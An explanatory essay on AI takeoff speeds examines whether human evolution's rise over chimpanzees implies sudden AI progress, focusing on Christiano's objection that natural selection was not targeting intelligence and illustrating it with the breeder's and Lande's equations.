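# Does it matter for AI that evolution was not selecting for intelligence?

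## Why would human evolution suggest that AI could advance suddenly?

Takeoff usually means the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Researchers disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. This matters because a gradual takeoff would leave time to test systems slightly below human level and to win government support, as the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, while a sudden one would leave almost none.

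There is no past AI takeoff to study, so people reason from other large changes, often the rise of humans. Within a few million years, one line of African apes went from being unremarkable animals to dominating most of the planet. Some writers infer that AI could advance suddenly too. Others, notably the AI researcher Paul Christiano, object that natural selection was not selecting for technology, whereas AI developers continually select for useful abilities.

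### Fitness, and the split from the chimpanzees

Natural selection is the process by which some inherited traits become more common because their carriers leave more surviving offspring. It directly favours only fitness, which is an organism's expected reproductive success. Sharp eyes or a large brain will spread only if their benefits to fitness in a given environment outweigh their drawbacks. The human brain's energy use is a large drawback, at roughly 20% of the body's total.

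That figure comes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), the fullest statement of the case for a sudden takeoff by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper also gives the standard formulas for how quickly selection works. If a new mutation gives its carriers an average fitness of 1 + s, against a population average of 1, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. A mutation with a 3% fitness advantage in a population of 500,000 therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading, and takes about 875 generations if it does.

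The human and chimpanzee lines split about seven million years ago, though estimates vary by a million years or more and Yudkowsky uses five million. At 20 to 25 years per generation, that is roughly 280,000 to 350,000 generations, enough for about 300 to 400 spreads of the kind just described if they happened one after another. Many mutations can spread at the same time, so the total number of changes could be much larger. But Yudkowsky points out that complex machinery has to evolve in sequence, because its later parts help only once the earlier ones are common. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, so the time since the split is short by comparison.

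The anatomy is consistent with humans and chimpanzees having separated recently. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's (Yudkowsky says four) and has a larger prefrontal cortex, but the overall layout is much the same. Even so, the two species have very different positions in the world. Chimpanzees number in the hundreds of thousands and live in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa, while humans number more than eight billion, have nuclear weapons and have walked on the Moon.

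### The inference, step by step

Written out, the argument from these facts to AI runs as follows:

1. The human and chimpanzee lines split recently, and the biological differences between them are small by evolutionary standards.
2. Humans nevertheless have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees.
3. So a small change to the design of a mind has, at least once, brought a huge gain in power.
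4. The reason lies in the nature of minds in general, and not in some peculiarity of apes or of natural selection.
5. So a small change to an AI system might bring a huge gain in power too.

Few people dispute the first two premises, although "small" can mislead, because a few hundred thousand generations can add up to many changes, which are treated as one in the third step. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which is a claim about design space, the set of possible minds or AI systems together with the changes that lead from one to another. AI developers may see a similar jump if design space has a region near the human level where small changes produce large gains in ability, but they may not if the jump came from the way natural selection happened to move through the space. Even someone who accepts every premise can conclude only that AI might advance suddenly, since the evidence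 comes from one species.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

The inference became prominent through an online debate in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI that improves its own design, uses each improvement to make the next, and quickly surpasses human ability. Yudkowsky's main argument was this feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement. He used human evolution as a supporting argument that intelligence can leap even without the loop.

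In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky called human brains "effectively discontinuous" with those of chimpanzees. He guessed that apes that had to model one another's behaviour became better at modelling themselves, which made language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals, so each improvement made the next one more valuable. On this account, the gap came from a series of improvements that never began in the chimpanzee line, not from a single mutation.

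Eight days later, Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) cautiously drew the lesson for AI. The gap between humans and chimpanzees, he wrote, "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, where adding one last component makes a mind far more powerful. He also gave reasons for doubt. Enough time has passed since the split for considerable complex adaptation, so the gap could come from a cascade of changes rather than one missing component. The comparison might not apply at all to systems that programmers build. The decisive change might also have been in motivation, with more curious individuals putting the brainpower they already had to new uses. In that case, he wrote, one should expect AI to be more effective at earlier stages than the evolutionary record would suggest, and not to make the same jump. This concession is close to the objection Christiano later made.

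In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson grouped the arrival of humans with farming and industry as the last three events that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's overall capacity. But he doubted that one small project could cause the next such event alone. He argued that tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, explicitly aiming to use better tools to build better tools. The team foresaw much of the future, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

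Hanson also argued that humans left chimpanzees so far behind because useful genes rarely cross between species. Once early humans had stumbled on key improvements to the brain, chimpanzees had no way to get them. Humans could copy farming and industry from their neighbours, so the pioneers' lead stayed smaller. Yudkowsky replied that a human could not simply copy an AI's improved cortical algorithm; Hanson asked why other AIs could not. They never settled the point, but it bears more on who ends up ahead than on how suddenly the most advanced AI improves, since a sudden advance would still be sudden if every laboratory copied it within a month.

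AI Impacts' later *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, bears more directly on the third premise. Hanson said that research on human uniqueness traces language and cultural learning to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in its architecture. He added that evidence of a large architectural difference between human and primate brains would change his view of intelligence. He also said human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast looks much less plausible now, but his reading of the primate evidence does not depend on it.

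### The 2013 paper: from a jump to a curve

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses human evolution in a different argument, which readers often confuse with the threshold argument. This one concerns how much intelligence a mind gains from each extra unit of effort put into improving it. If every step took ten times as much effort as the one before, a self-improving AI would soon stall. Yudkowsky looked for signs of such an increase in the fossil record and found none. By his dates, the early hominin *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to evolve into *Homo sapiens*. If the effort required had risen steeply, the second stage should have taken much longer than the first.

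Brain size is a second piece of evidence. If better neural wiring had only let hominins do the same thinking more efficiently, their brains should have shrunk to save energy. Instead they grew, so both larger brains and better thinking must still have brought a net gain in fitness. And if further gains in intelligence had become harder to achieve, hominins should have slowed down and other species should have narrowed the gap, but none did.

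The 2013 argument doesn't require a sudden jump in intelligence during evolution. Steady improvement is enough, because the acceleration comes later, when the AI takes over the work of improving itself. Someone could accept this argument and still reject the idea of a threshold between apes and humans, or the reverse.

In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky described selection on the hominin line as a steady, roughly constant force. In the 2013 paper, he acknowledged that selection had almost certainly come to focus more on brains as hominins did more interesting things with them. The human lead could therefore reflect much more selection rather than an unusually large return on each change. Increasing returns might explain the gap, he wrote, but the shift in selection meant that nobody could firmly conclude that they did. He still held that the evolutionary record ruled out sharply diminishing returns,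 which was all his argument about self-improvement required.

### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

Words like "jump" and "leap" cover two different claims. The more exact one is that there is a discontinuity, a single advance that lifts some measure far above its past trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it equals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-like breadth.) If a measure has been rising by r a year and one advance adds J at once, the discontinuity is J/r years. If the trend is exponential, we can count doublings instead. For example, if a measure doubles every two years and then suddenly grows eightfold, it has doubled three times at once, which is a discontinuity of six years.

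The group's example is computer chess, where one advance in 2007 equaled a little over five years of previous progress. Discontinuities of more than ten years appear to be rare in technologies that people were already trying to improve. AI Impacts had verified about five when it wrote the review. The count excludes first appearances because they are uninformative. For example, the first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which equals infinitely many years of progress. The group was not convinced by any argument that AGI would be a special case, including the argument from hominins, but regarded the question as open.

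Progress can be very fast without any discontinuity. In a feedback loop where each improvement slightly speeds up the next, no step stands out from the trend, yet the whole process may be over in months. The Astral Codex Ten essay on the later debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the growth rate is the same. A discontinuity can also have little effect on the world, as happened with the chess advance of 2007.

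Human evolution was clearly fast by evolutionary standards. It took seven million years, about 1.4% of the time since the Cambrian period, when animal life diversified some 500 million years ago. The same share of the seven decades since AI research began would be about one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes this comparison but calls it forced. It is much less clear whether the human rise was also discontinuous. There were many intermediate creatures during those seven million years, among them *Homo erectus*, which spread over most of the Old World and probably had language but no mathematics. The rise would count as discontinuous only if a single step accounted for most of the change, and the evidence in the debate does not identify such a step.

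### What exactly jumped?

The answer also depends on whether one measures individual intelligence, group capability or effect on the world. Individual intelligence is what a single brain can work out alone. Group capability is what a population can do by sharing and storing what its members learn. Both of these, along with population size and time, produce effects on the world such as cities, weapons and a changed atmosphere.

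The third premise of the inference treats effect on the world as evidence of how a mind is designed, and the other measures complicate that step. AI Impacts doubts that humans owe their success to vastly superior individual intelligence, and suggests that they may owe it instead to vastly superior group intelligence, gained through innovations such as language. Yudkowsky notes that no lone human brain built a nuclear weapon, so the more of the gap one attributes to writing and large populations, the less is left for better brains to explain. But he argues that these factors depend on one another, since chimpanzees with a device for passing skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra.

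Most of humanity's present power arrived after the biological change was essentially complete. The people who first planted crops, some ten thousand years ago, numbered only a few million and had brains with the same basic structure as those of the people who built nuclear reactors. Brain size, the closest thing in the fossil record to a measure of individual intelligence, grew along a line that Yudkowsky describes as straight or moderately accelerating. Of these measures, effect on the world rose most steeply, but natural selection never directly favoured it. Selection did favour the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, and AI Impacts finds it quite unclear whether humans pulled further ahead of earlier hominins in that ability than those hominins had of the animals before them.

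## What exactly is the objection, and who made it?

On 23 February 2018, AI Impacts published a brief version of the objection as a reply to the argument from human evolution, in its review of reasons to expect a discontinuity near AGI. The next day Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, published a fuller version in a blog essay, *Takeoff speeds*.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts announced the review in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), where she noted that Christiano had basically the same idea at the same time, namely to write the arguments down. Many of them had existed mainly in personal conversations, so the objection may be older than both texts. A short wiki entry, *Changing selection pressures argument*, credits Christiano with making the objection first and uses the name that Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gave it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

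### The short version

AI Impacts replied that evolution was probably not selecting for the things humans excel at. If so, humans and chimpanzees differ most in abilities that selection had hardly acted on, and the size of the gap is weak evidence about how progress would look if someone pursued those abilities deliberately.

The group inferred from this that if someone did select for human-like success, it should be possible, and at some point likely, to produce humanlike but somewhat less capable agents with chimpanzee-sized brains. Real chimpanzees would then be a poor guide to what a brain of that size can do. Many useful minds between ape and human would be possible that natural selection never produced.

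Christiano went further in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018). He found it conceivable that an intelligence only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete humans "pretty badly" at those tasks. His reason was the history of chess. People once thought that playing chess well drew on the whole of human intelligence, but a computation much smaller than an insect's brain was enough to beat them. Science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but he thought it unclear how much better.

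Nobody has bred apes for engineering, so these are predictions rather than evidence. Chess is also a narrow task, and much of the disagreement is about minds that can do many different things. Still, someone who accepts the objection should expect systems well short of human level to be useful if people build them to be useful.

AI Impacts also listed findings that could make the argument from human evolution compelling. One would be a measure of cognitive ability on which individual humans are radically superior to apes, and for which evolution was plausibly optimizing, perhaps indirectly. The objection would then no longer explain the human jump, because selection would have favoured that ability all along.

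### Christiano's argument in premises

Christiano was defending a general rule. It is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself, so somebody should build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system should already have a very large effect on the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because their brains are so similar to ours and their effect on the world is so much smaller. Christiano considered this comparison the best argument for a sudden takeoff. His answer, which Ngo reproduces at length, runs roughly as follows:

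1. Natural selection on chimpanzees does not primarily favour technology, science or the accumulation of culture.
2. The fitness value of a skill can change quickly as a species and its environment change, so selection can start to favour a skill that it previously ignored.
3. Selection brings steady progress on whatever it selects for, but other traits can change very rapidly.
4. AI developers will select for usefulness throughout.
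5. So the usefulness of AI is likely to rise much more smoothly than human power did.

Christiano writes that there must be some overlap between what evolution selects for in chimpanzees and distinctively human abilities, or humans would never have evolved. But he thinks the overlap is small enough that we shouldn't be surprised if simple changes would make a chimpanzee much better at designing technology or accumulating culture. Strong selection on a trait over a long time has probably already found most of the easy improvements, but easy improvements may remain in other traits. Christiano can therefore accept that a small biological change made humans vastly more powerful, and dispute only what this tells us about minds in general.

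Yudkowsky's 2008 account of language could serve as an example of how the value of a skill changes. Persuasiveness is worth little to an ape that cannot talk, but it becomes valuable once the apes around it can. Selection then starts to favour persuasion, although natural selection itself has not changed. Christiano expected no such shift in AI projects, but he noted that something similar often happens during stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training a neural network, which adjusts the network in many small steps to improve its score. He therefore allowed that one system might acquire an ability abruptly. His claim was about the machine learning community as a whole, which trains many systems and keeps the useful ones.

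The objection depends mostly on the claim that selection brings steady progress on what it selects for. We can call the quantity that a process selects on its target metric, and any other quantity that changes along with it a side metric. For natural selection, the target metric is fitness, and the ability to build rockets is a side metric. Christiano supported the distinction by observing that features of human technology change rapidly all the time when nobody is optimizing them. AI Impacts gives a deliberately silly example: the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns might suddenly increase if some rich person became interested. Nuclear weapons, a more serious example, brought a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Armies had always cared about explosive power, though, so it isn't always clear whether something is a target metric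 or a side metric.

AI Impacts also gives a theoretical reason to expect smooth progress in whatever people value directly. Suppose that existing guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that guns would become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach the higher speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more. The group did not know how well the evidence supports this reasoning. The reasoning also requires people to foresee the payoff, so it applies much better to AI developers than to natural selection.

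Christiano summarized his view as "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". He rejected the alternative that evolution had been selecting for usefulness all along but could not produce it until humans. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss his summary in the transcript of a later debate about the essay.

### Why selection could miss something so valuable

An obvious reply is that evolution must have been selecting for intelligence all along, because natural selection always favours fitness and intelligence has greatly increased human fitness. In the passage that Ngo quotes, Christiano answered that natural selection has two limits.

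Under natural selection, a mutation spreads because it helps its carriers in their current environment, not because it will help their descendants a thousand generations later. A mutation that gave an ape a slightly better grasp of abstract rules might be the first step toward mathematics. But if this doesn't help apes, and the extra brain tissue uses energy, selection will remove the mutation, whereas a breeder who wanted mathematicians would keep it.

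Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Suppose one member of a band of 50 apes discovers a better way to open nuts, and the method gives anyone who uses it 2% more surviving offspring. If all 50 copy it, the band gains as many extra offspring as one average ape would have. But the inventor gains only the same 2% as everyone else, so selection doesn't favour the genes that made the invention possible unless the inventor's relatives benefit most or the whole band outgrows its neighbours. Teaching is even harder for selection to favour, because the teacher gives up time and the pupils get most of the benefit. Christiano wrote that individuals "barely benefit at all" from passing knowledge on to the next generation.

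That is probably too strong, since pupils are often the teacher's own children. Ngo later objected that many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite the same obstacle. But Christiano needs only the weaker claim that individuals benefited much less than the group. Selection for knowledge-sharing could then have been weak for a long time, even though knowledge-sharing eventually made the species dominant.

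### Weak selection or misdirected selection?

People often confuse two claims about evolution before humans. The weak selection claim is that intelligence helped apes only a little, so it rose slowly until the pressure increased. The misdirected selection claim is that the pressure may have been strong, but it favoured abilities such as finding fruit and keeping track of rivals, which overlap only partly with those that science and technology require.

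Horse breeding shows the difference. A farmer who occasionally picks the sturdier of two foals is selecting weakly for pulling strength, while a racehorse breeder is selecting very strongly for speed. Neither will produce good plough horses quickly, and a new owner who wanted them might make rapid progress at first with either herd.

Refuting each claim would take different evidence. If social competition among apes strongly favoured larger brains for millions of years, the claim that selection was weak is wrong. The claim that selection was misdirected could still be right, because outwitting a rival is a different task from designing a tool. To refute that claim, someone would have to show that the abilities apes needed were largely the same as those needed to develop technology.

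They also have different implications for AI. If humans advanced suddenly because selection for intelligence went from weak to strong, the closest parallel in AI would be a sudden increase in effort, which could happen even if developers had always wanted the same thing, because funding and computing power can grow quickly. If humans advanced suddenly because selection changed direction, then it matters a great deal that developers keep aiming at usefulness. Christiano's phrase about evolution shifting from "not caring about X" to "caring about X" fits either reading, but his conclusion about AI depends mainly on the direction of selection.

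Readers have taken the objection both ways. One reader, commenting on *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early reply to Christiano, focused mostly on when strong selection began. The reader described evolution as wandering randomly until very recently, when it began to optimize quite strongly for general intelligence and made fast progress. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, emphasized what was being selected for. He wrote that even if humans were as "dumb" at optimization as evolution, he would still expect a continuous takeoff as long as they kept evaluating AI systems by how useful they are.

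### Shah's restatement

Ngo summarized the objection as saying that evolution was discontinuous because it "was dumb in certain ways", and that AGI might be discontinuous because humans are dumb in certain ways too. Shah replied that the point was that evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb. He said he would rather drop words like "trying", "dumb" and "optimization", and talk only about what is and isn't selected for. In those terms, evolution was not selecting for intelligence or proto-culture (the beginnings of cultural learning), whereas humans will select for both.

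Shah illustrated this with a physicist who has studied a good deal of physics and then takes up abstract algebra to work on general relativity. Thanks to the earlier training, the physicist learns algebra much faster than an ordinary beginner. A graph of the physicist's ability would show a sharp jump in algebra but not in physics. Shah argued that it would be odd to explain the jump as an oversight in how the physicist learned algebra, because the physicist wasn't trying to learn algebra in the first place.

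Ngo thought that, because culture is eventually very useful for fitness, saying that evolution was not optimizing for culture is roughly equivalent to saying that it was optimizing for fitness badly. Shah agreed that the second description isn't wrong, but thought it was a poor basis for prediction. Someone who concluded from the physicist's success that the real goal had always been algebra would make bad guesses about what the physicist would study next. Shah also admitted that his example overstated the case, since it is much more reasonable to say that evolution always optimizes for fitness.

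The two descriptions raise different worries about AI. If evolution was selecting for the right thing but doing it badly, the worry is that human researchers will also be bad at finding improvements and might overlook an important one for years. If evolution was selecting for something else, the worry is that researchers might be too. Shah told Ngo that a convincing reply would have to show this second problem. He also thought that humans are much better than evolution at long-term optimization. Shah's version is closer to what Christiano wrote about AI, but Ngo had some basis for his reading, because Christiano's remarks about foresight describe a way in which natural selection is bad at increasing fitness.

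### How much follows for AI

Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", but he expected fast progress. His definition, which he and Yudkowsky quote, is that there will be a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year, the starting rate in Christiano's essay, doubling takes about 23 years. So even the "slow" scenario would be an unprecedented economic transformation. Ngo said that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view.

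Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones arrive. Yudkowsky thought this was misleading. He replied that the impact comes earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect a large impact to come later relative to today.

The objection also gives no direct evidence that AI progress will be smooth. If it succeeds, human evolution stops being a good reason to expect a jump, and Christiano concluded that evolution does not "tell us much" either way. He expected smooth progress mainly because of the record of other technologies, where worse versions usually come first. AI Impacts similarly relied on the rarity of large discontinuities. Someone who thought that record was irrelevant to AI could accept everything Christiano said about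 chimpanzees and still not know whether to expect a jump. The objection also doesn't address the argument from recursive self-improvement, which doesn't depend on how humans evolved.

Christiano expected only usefulness to improve smoothly. He wrote that progress in usefulness is "much more likely to be linear", though he can't have meant a straight line, because he also predicted acceleration. By his own reasoning, abilities that nobody measures or pays for could still change abruptly. This gap is significant for safety because a dangerous ability might well be one of them.

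### Two and a half years with few replies

Yudkowsky's first reaction, recorded in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, was brief. He thought the AI Impacts review had raised the level of the debate by a lot, but he wanted many of its steps in more detail. The review had answered the observation that hominids got better at science and engineering so quickly by saying that evolution had not optimized for ability in them. He did not find it intuitive that this was any answer. He could imagine one argument behind the reply but wasn't sure it was the intended one. His complaint was fair, because the review's short reply on human evolution doesn't explain why progress should be smoother on a target metric than on a side metric, and the review gives a reason only in its separate passage about guns. Christiano stated that premise as part of the argument itself.

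*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* disputes the premise itself. The post describes all possible designs as a landscape, where height is a design's score on some measure. Evolution moves through the landscape in small steps, so a very rapid change in score means that it crossed a cliff, or at least a steep slope. A process that always looks for the steepest route on a given measure is more likely to find that measure's cliffs than a process heading in some other direction. Selecting directly for intelligence could therefore make progress less smooth. The post says that nobody knows enough about the landscape to predict how direct selection would move through it, and that human evolution is only weak evidence for sudden progress. Still, the argument shows that steady selection does not guarantee steady improvement. The post also argues that AI researchers are unlikely to select for intelligence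 directly, since they have often relied on narrow substitutes.

Several readers of Christiano's essay wrote that the objection, with its comparison to chimpanzees, had moved them toward expecting continuous progress. At least one reader moved the other way after finding the essay less persuasive than expected. Fourteen months after the two texts appeared, another reader asked publicly where the rebuttals were. Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said they had not found time to write a full response, and that nobody should take this as agreement.

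By 2020 Ngo found it "disappointing that such an influential argument has received so little engagement", so he wrote a post engaging with it. He judged the objection plausible but far from fully convincing, and moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. When a commenter asked why he hadn't moved further, he pointed out that the debate had several layers: an argument that AI would improve itself very fast, the human example supporting it, Christiano's objection to the example, and his own reply to the objection. He thought people become less sure at each layer that they are still arguing about the right thing, so even a good reply at the fourth should not change anyone's overall view very much. Yudkowsky gave his own detailed response to Christiano's essay in September 2021.

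## How can steady selection produce what looks like a jump?

Christiano's objection depends on the premise that selection steadily improves the metric it targets, while other metrics can change very quickly. He supported this with examples from technology, but animal and plant breeders have a mathematical theory of it, because selecting for one trait usually changes others too. The theory shows how the premise could be true of human evolution, but also that a quite different process could have left the same record.

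### How selection on one trait changes another

Breeders predict their progress with the breeder's equation. For a single trait it is:

Δz̄ = h²S

Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. S is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences. If a farmer breeds only from maize plants that average 20 cm taller than the field as a whole, and the heritability is 0.5, the next generation will be about 10 cm taller on average.

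Evolutionary biologists usually write the equation in another form, which *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* derives from the first. They multiply the trait's genetic variance by β, the selection pressure, which is the amount by which relative fitness rises for each extra unit of the trait. This form extends to any number of traits as Δz̄ = Gβ, often called Lande's equation after the biologist Russell Lande. With two traits it becomes:

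Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

G₁₁ and G₂₂ are the genetic variances of the two traits. G₁₂ is their genetic covariance, which is positive if genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other, and negative if they tend to lower it. β₁ and β₂ are the selection pressures on each trait. Selection on the first trait can therefore change the second through G₁₂, even when β₂ is zero. Biologists call this a correlated response.

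Dairy cattle are a well-documented case. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that average milk yield rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kg a year between 1964 and 2004, while breeders selected mainly for milk. Breeders weren't trying to reduce fertility, but by 2004 cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota had kept an unselected herd alongside one selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected herd, so selection for milk must have caused most of the change in both traits.

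Milk yield rose in almost a straight line, as Christiano's premise would suggest. Forty years of selection noticeably shifted about 40% of the genetic markers the researchers examined, but no variant spread to the whole population, so the progress came from a great many small changes, which helps explain why it was steady. Fertility, the side metric, fell in almost a straight line too, so a trait doesn't jump just because nobody is selecting for it. While G and β stay the same, a side metric changes as steadily as the target metric, and something else has to change before it speeds up.

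In this case, the breeders changed their aims. They began to select for fertility and health as well as milk, and pregnancy rates have risen since about 2000. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes part of the recovery to the new aims and part to better management, because actual pregnancy rates rose faster than the genetic estimates. Cattle are therefore an imperfect test of how quickly a neglected trait responds once breeders select for it.

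### Foraging and technology

We can apply the equation to Christiano's argument with an imaginary ape population that has two traits, foraging skill and technological skill. Each has a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.1, so genes that raise one tend slightly to raise the other. At first only foraging skill affects fitness, so β = (0.01, 0). Each generation, foraging skill rises by 0.01 and technological skill by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

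Then the environment changes so that technological skill matters as much as foraging, which makes β = (0.01, 0.01). Both skills now rise by 0.011 per generation. Technological skill improves eleven times as fast as before, and foraging skill only 1.1 times as fast.

We can also work out what happens to fitness, the target metric. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* explains that each β is the slope of the logarithm of average fitness with respect to the average of that trait. So we can multiply each trait's change by its β and add the results, which gives β·Gβ. Before the shift, this is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per generation. After it, this is 0.01 × 0.011 + 0.01 × 0.011 = 0.00022. Fitness is rising 2.2 times as fast, a change of pace that would look modest on a plot of fitness but dramatic on a plot of technology.

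The contrast depends on how much the two skills overlap. With both variances at 1, the covariance equals the correlation, and the same calculation gives:

| Genetic correlation | Speed-up in technological skill | Speed-up in fitness gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 times | 2.02 times |
| 0.1 | 11 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 3 times | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 2.1 times | 3.8 times |

This is why it matters to Christiano that the overlap between what helps a chimpanzee and what helps an engineer is small. If the correlation were above a half, fitness would speed up more than technology. The new selection pressure also can't be too strong. At a correlation of 0.1, if technology came to matter ten times as much as foraging, technological skill would rise 101 times as fast as before and fitness 103 times as fast, so fitness would look no steadier than technological skill.

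The model can explain why technology began to advance quickly, but even the elevenfold increase is a change of speed, not a discontinuity in the sense AI Impacts uses. One generation after the shift brings only as much progress as eleven generations before it, and no single step stands out. If the shift took hundreds of generations, progress would speed up gradually.

The equation is also a simplification over long periods. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* points out that the equation relies on genetic values following a normal distribution, or bell curve. Keeping G fixed for thousands of generations is an extra assumption. The numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real apes.

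A change in selection or in the environment could also explain other apparent leaps in nature. In a footnote to *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo discusses invasive species, which spread rapidly in a new place, and runaway sexual selection, where a mating preference drives a trait to extremes. He thinks it more reasonable to describe both as changes in the objective than as a species quickly becoming much fitter in a given environment. He also suggests that multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion may be large discontinuities in evolution, but he doesn't attribute them to a change in objective.

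Shah's physicist learned abstract algebra quickly after years of physics. The physicist's aims had changed, as β does in the two-trait model, but the physics had also made algebra easier to learn, which the model leaves out. We could represent this by letting the genetic variance in technological skill double to 2 by the time selection begins to favour it. Technological skill would then rise by 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021 per generation, 21 times as fast as before. Someone who had studied algebra from the start would show no sudden rise. But an AI developer who always selected for overall usefulness could still see one ability improve suddenly once the skills it builds on were in place. Overall usefulness would still improve smoothly only if that ability made up a small enough part of it.

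### The same record without a change in selection

The rival explanation is that technological skill brings more power once it passes a threshold. Suppose selection never changes, so that β stays at (0.01, 0) and technological skill rises by 0.001 every generation. Power over the world equals technological skill until skill reaches 1. After that, each further unit of skill adds eleven units of power, perhaps because inventions can then build on one another.

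For comparison, suppose that power always equals skill in the changed-selection model, and that selection begins to favour technology at generation 1,000. Both populations start with zero skill.

| Generation | Skill, if selection changes | Skill, if there is a threshold | Power in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 2 | 12 |

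The two models produce the same power in every generation, so we could never tell from a record of cities, weapons and population which one was right. Yet the models have opposite implications for AI. If a developer selected for technological skill from the start, with a pressure of 0.01, skill would rise by 0.01 per generation. In the changed-selection model, power would also rise steadily by 0.01 per generation. In the threshold model, the developer would reach the threshold after 100 generations instead of 1,000, and power would then begin to rise eleven times as fast.

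*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay defending Christiano's view, draws a similar distinction between aircraft and nuclear weapons. Few people were working on powered flight before the Wright brothers, so a small team could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. A nuclear chain reaction needs several conditions to hold at once, so even a huge and steady effort would have produced a sudden result. The essay groups human intelligence with aircraft, but concedes that there are few useful stages between not flying and flying, so the Wright brothers' success also came partly from crossing a threshold.

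To tell the models apart, we need evidence about skill as well as power. If selection changed, inherited ability should have begun to improve much faster around the time that power did, whereas if there was a threshold, ability should have kept improving at its old pace while its effects grew. AI Impacts listed as an open question how brain size relates, quantitatively, to intelligence or to particular important skills. Without an answer, we can't use fossil brain sizes to chart how skill changed.

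Geneticists can also use Lande's equation in reverse, solving for β if they know G and how much each trait changed. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* used this method to estimate the selection that past breeders had applied, and checked it on a simulated example. In our example, changes of (0.01, 0.001) would show that selection had favoured foraging alone, and changes of (0.011, 0.011) that it had favoured both skills equally. But nobody can measure G directly in early hominins, and many of the relevant skills left no fossils.

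Both explanations can be true. If power helps individuals survive and have children, then skill becomes much more valuable to them once it passes the threshold, so β₂ rises too. The threshold would then have caused the change in selection. Evidence that selection shifted toward technology would therefore support Christiano's argument only if the shift came from something other than a steep rise in what skill could do, since AI developers might meet the same steep rise.

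### When the correlations change

β is only half of Lande's equation, and a change in G can also make a side metric speed up. Suppose β stays at (0.01, 0) but the covariance rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Technological skill now rises by 0.009 per generation, nine times as fast as before, while fitness continues to rise by exactly 0.0001. This fits Christiano's premise even better than a change in selection does, because the target metric doesn't speed up at all.

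Something like this may have happened to hominin brains. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which each female divides her energy among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Selection directly favours only fertility, which depends on ovarian follicles. But when individuals face difficult ecological problems and can keep benefiting from learning, perhaps because of culture, larger brains become correlated with higher fertility later in life, so brains expand as a by-product. Changing these conditions alone made the model produce adult brain and body sizes close to those of several hominin species.

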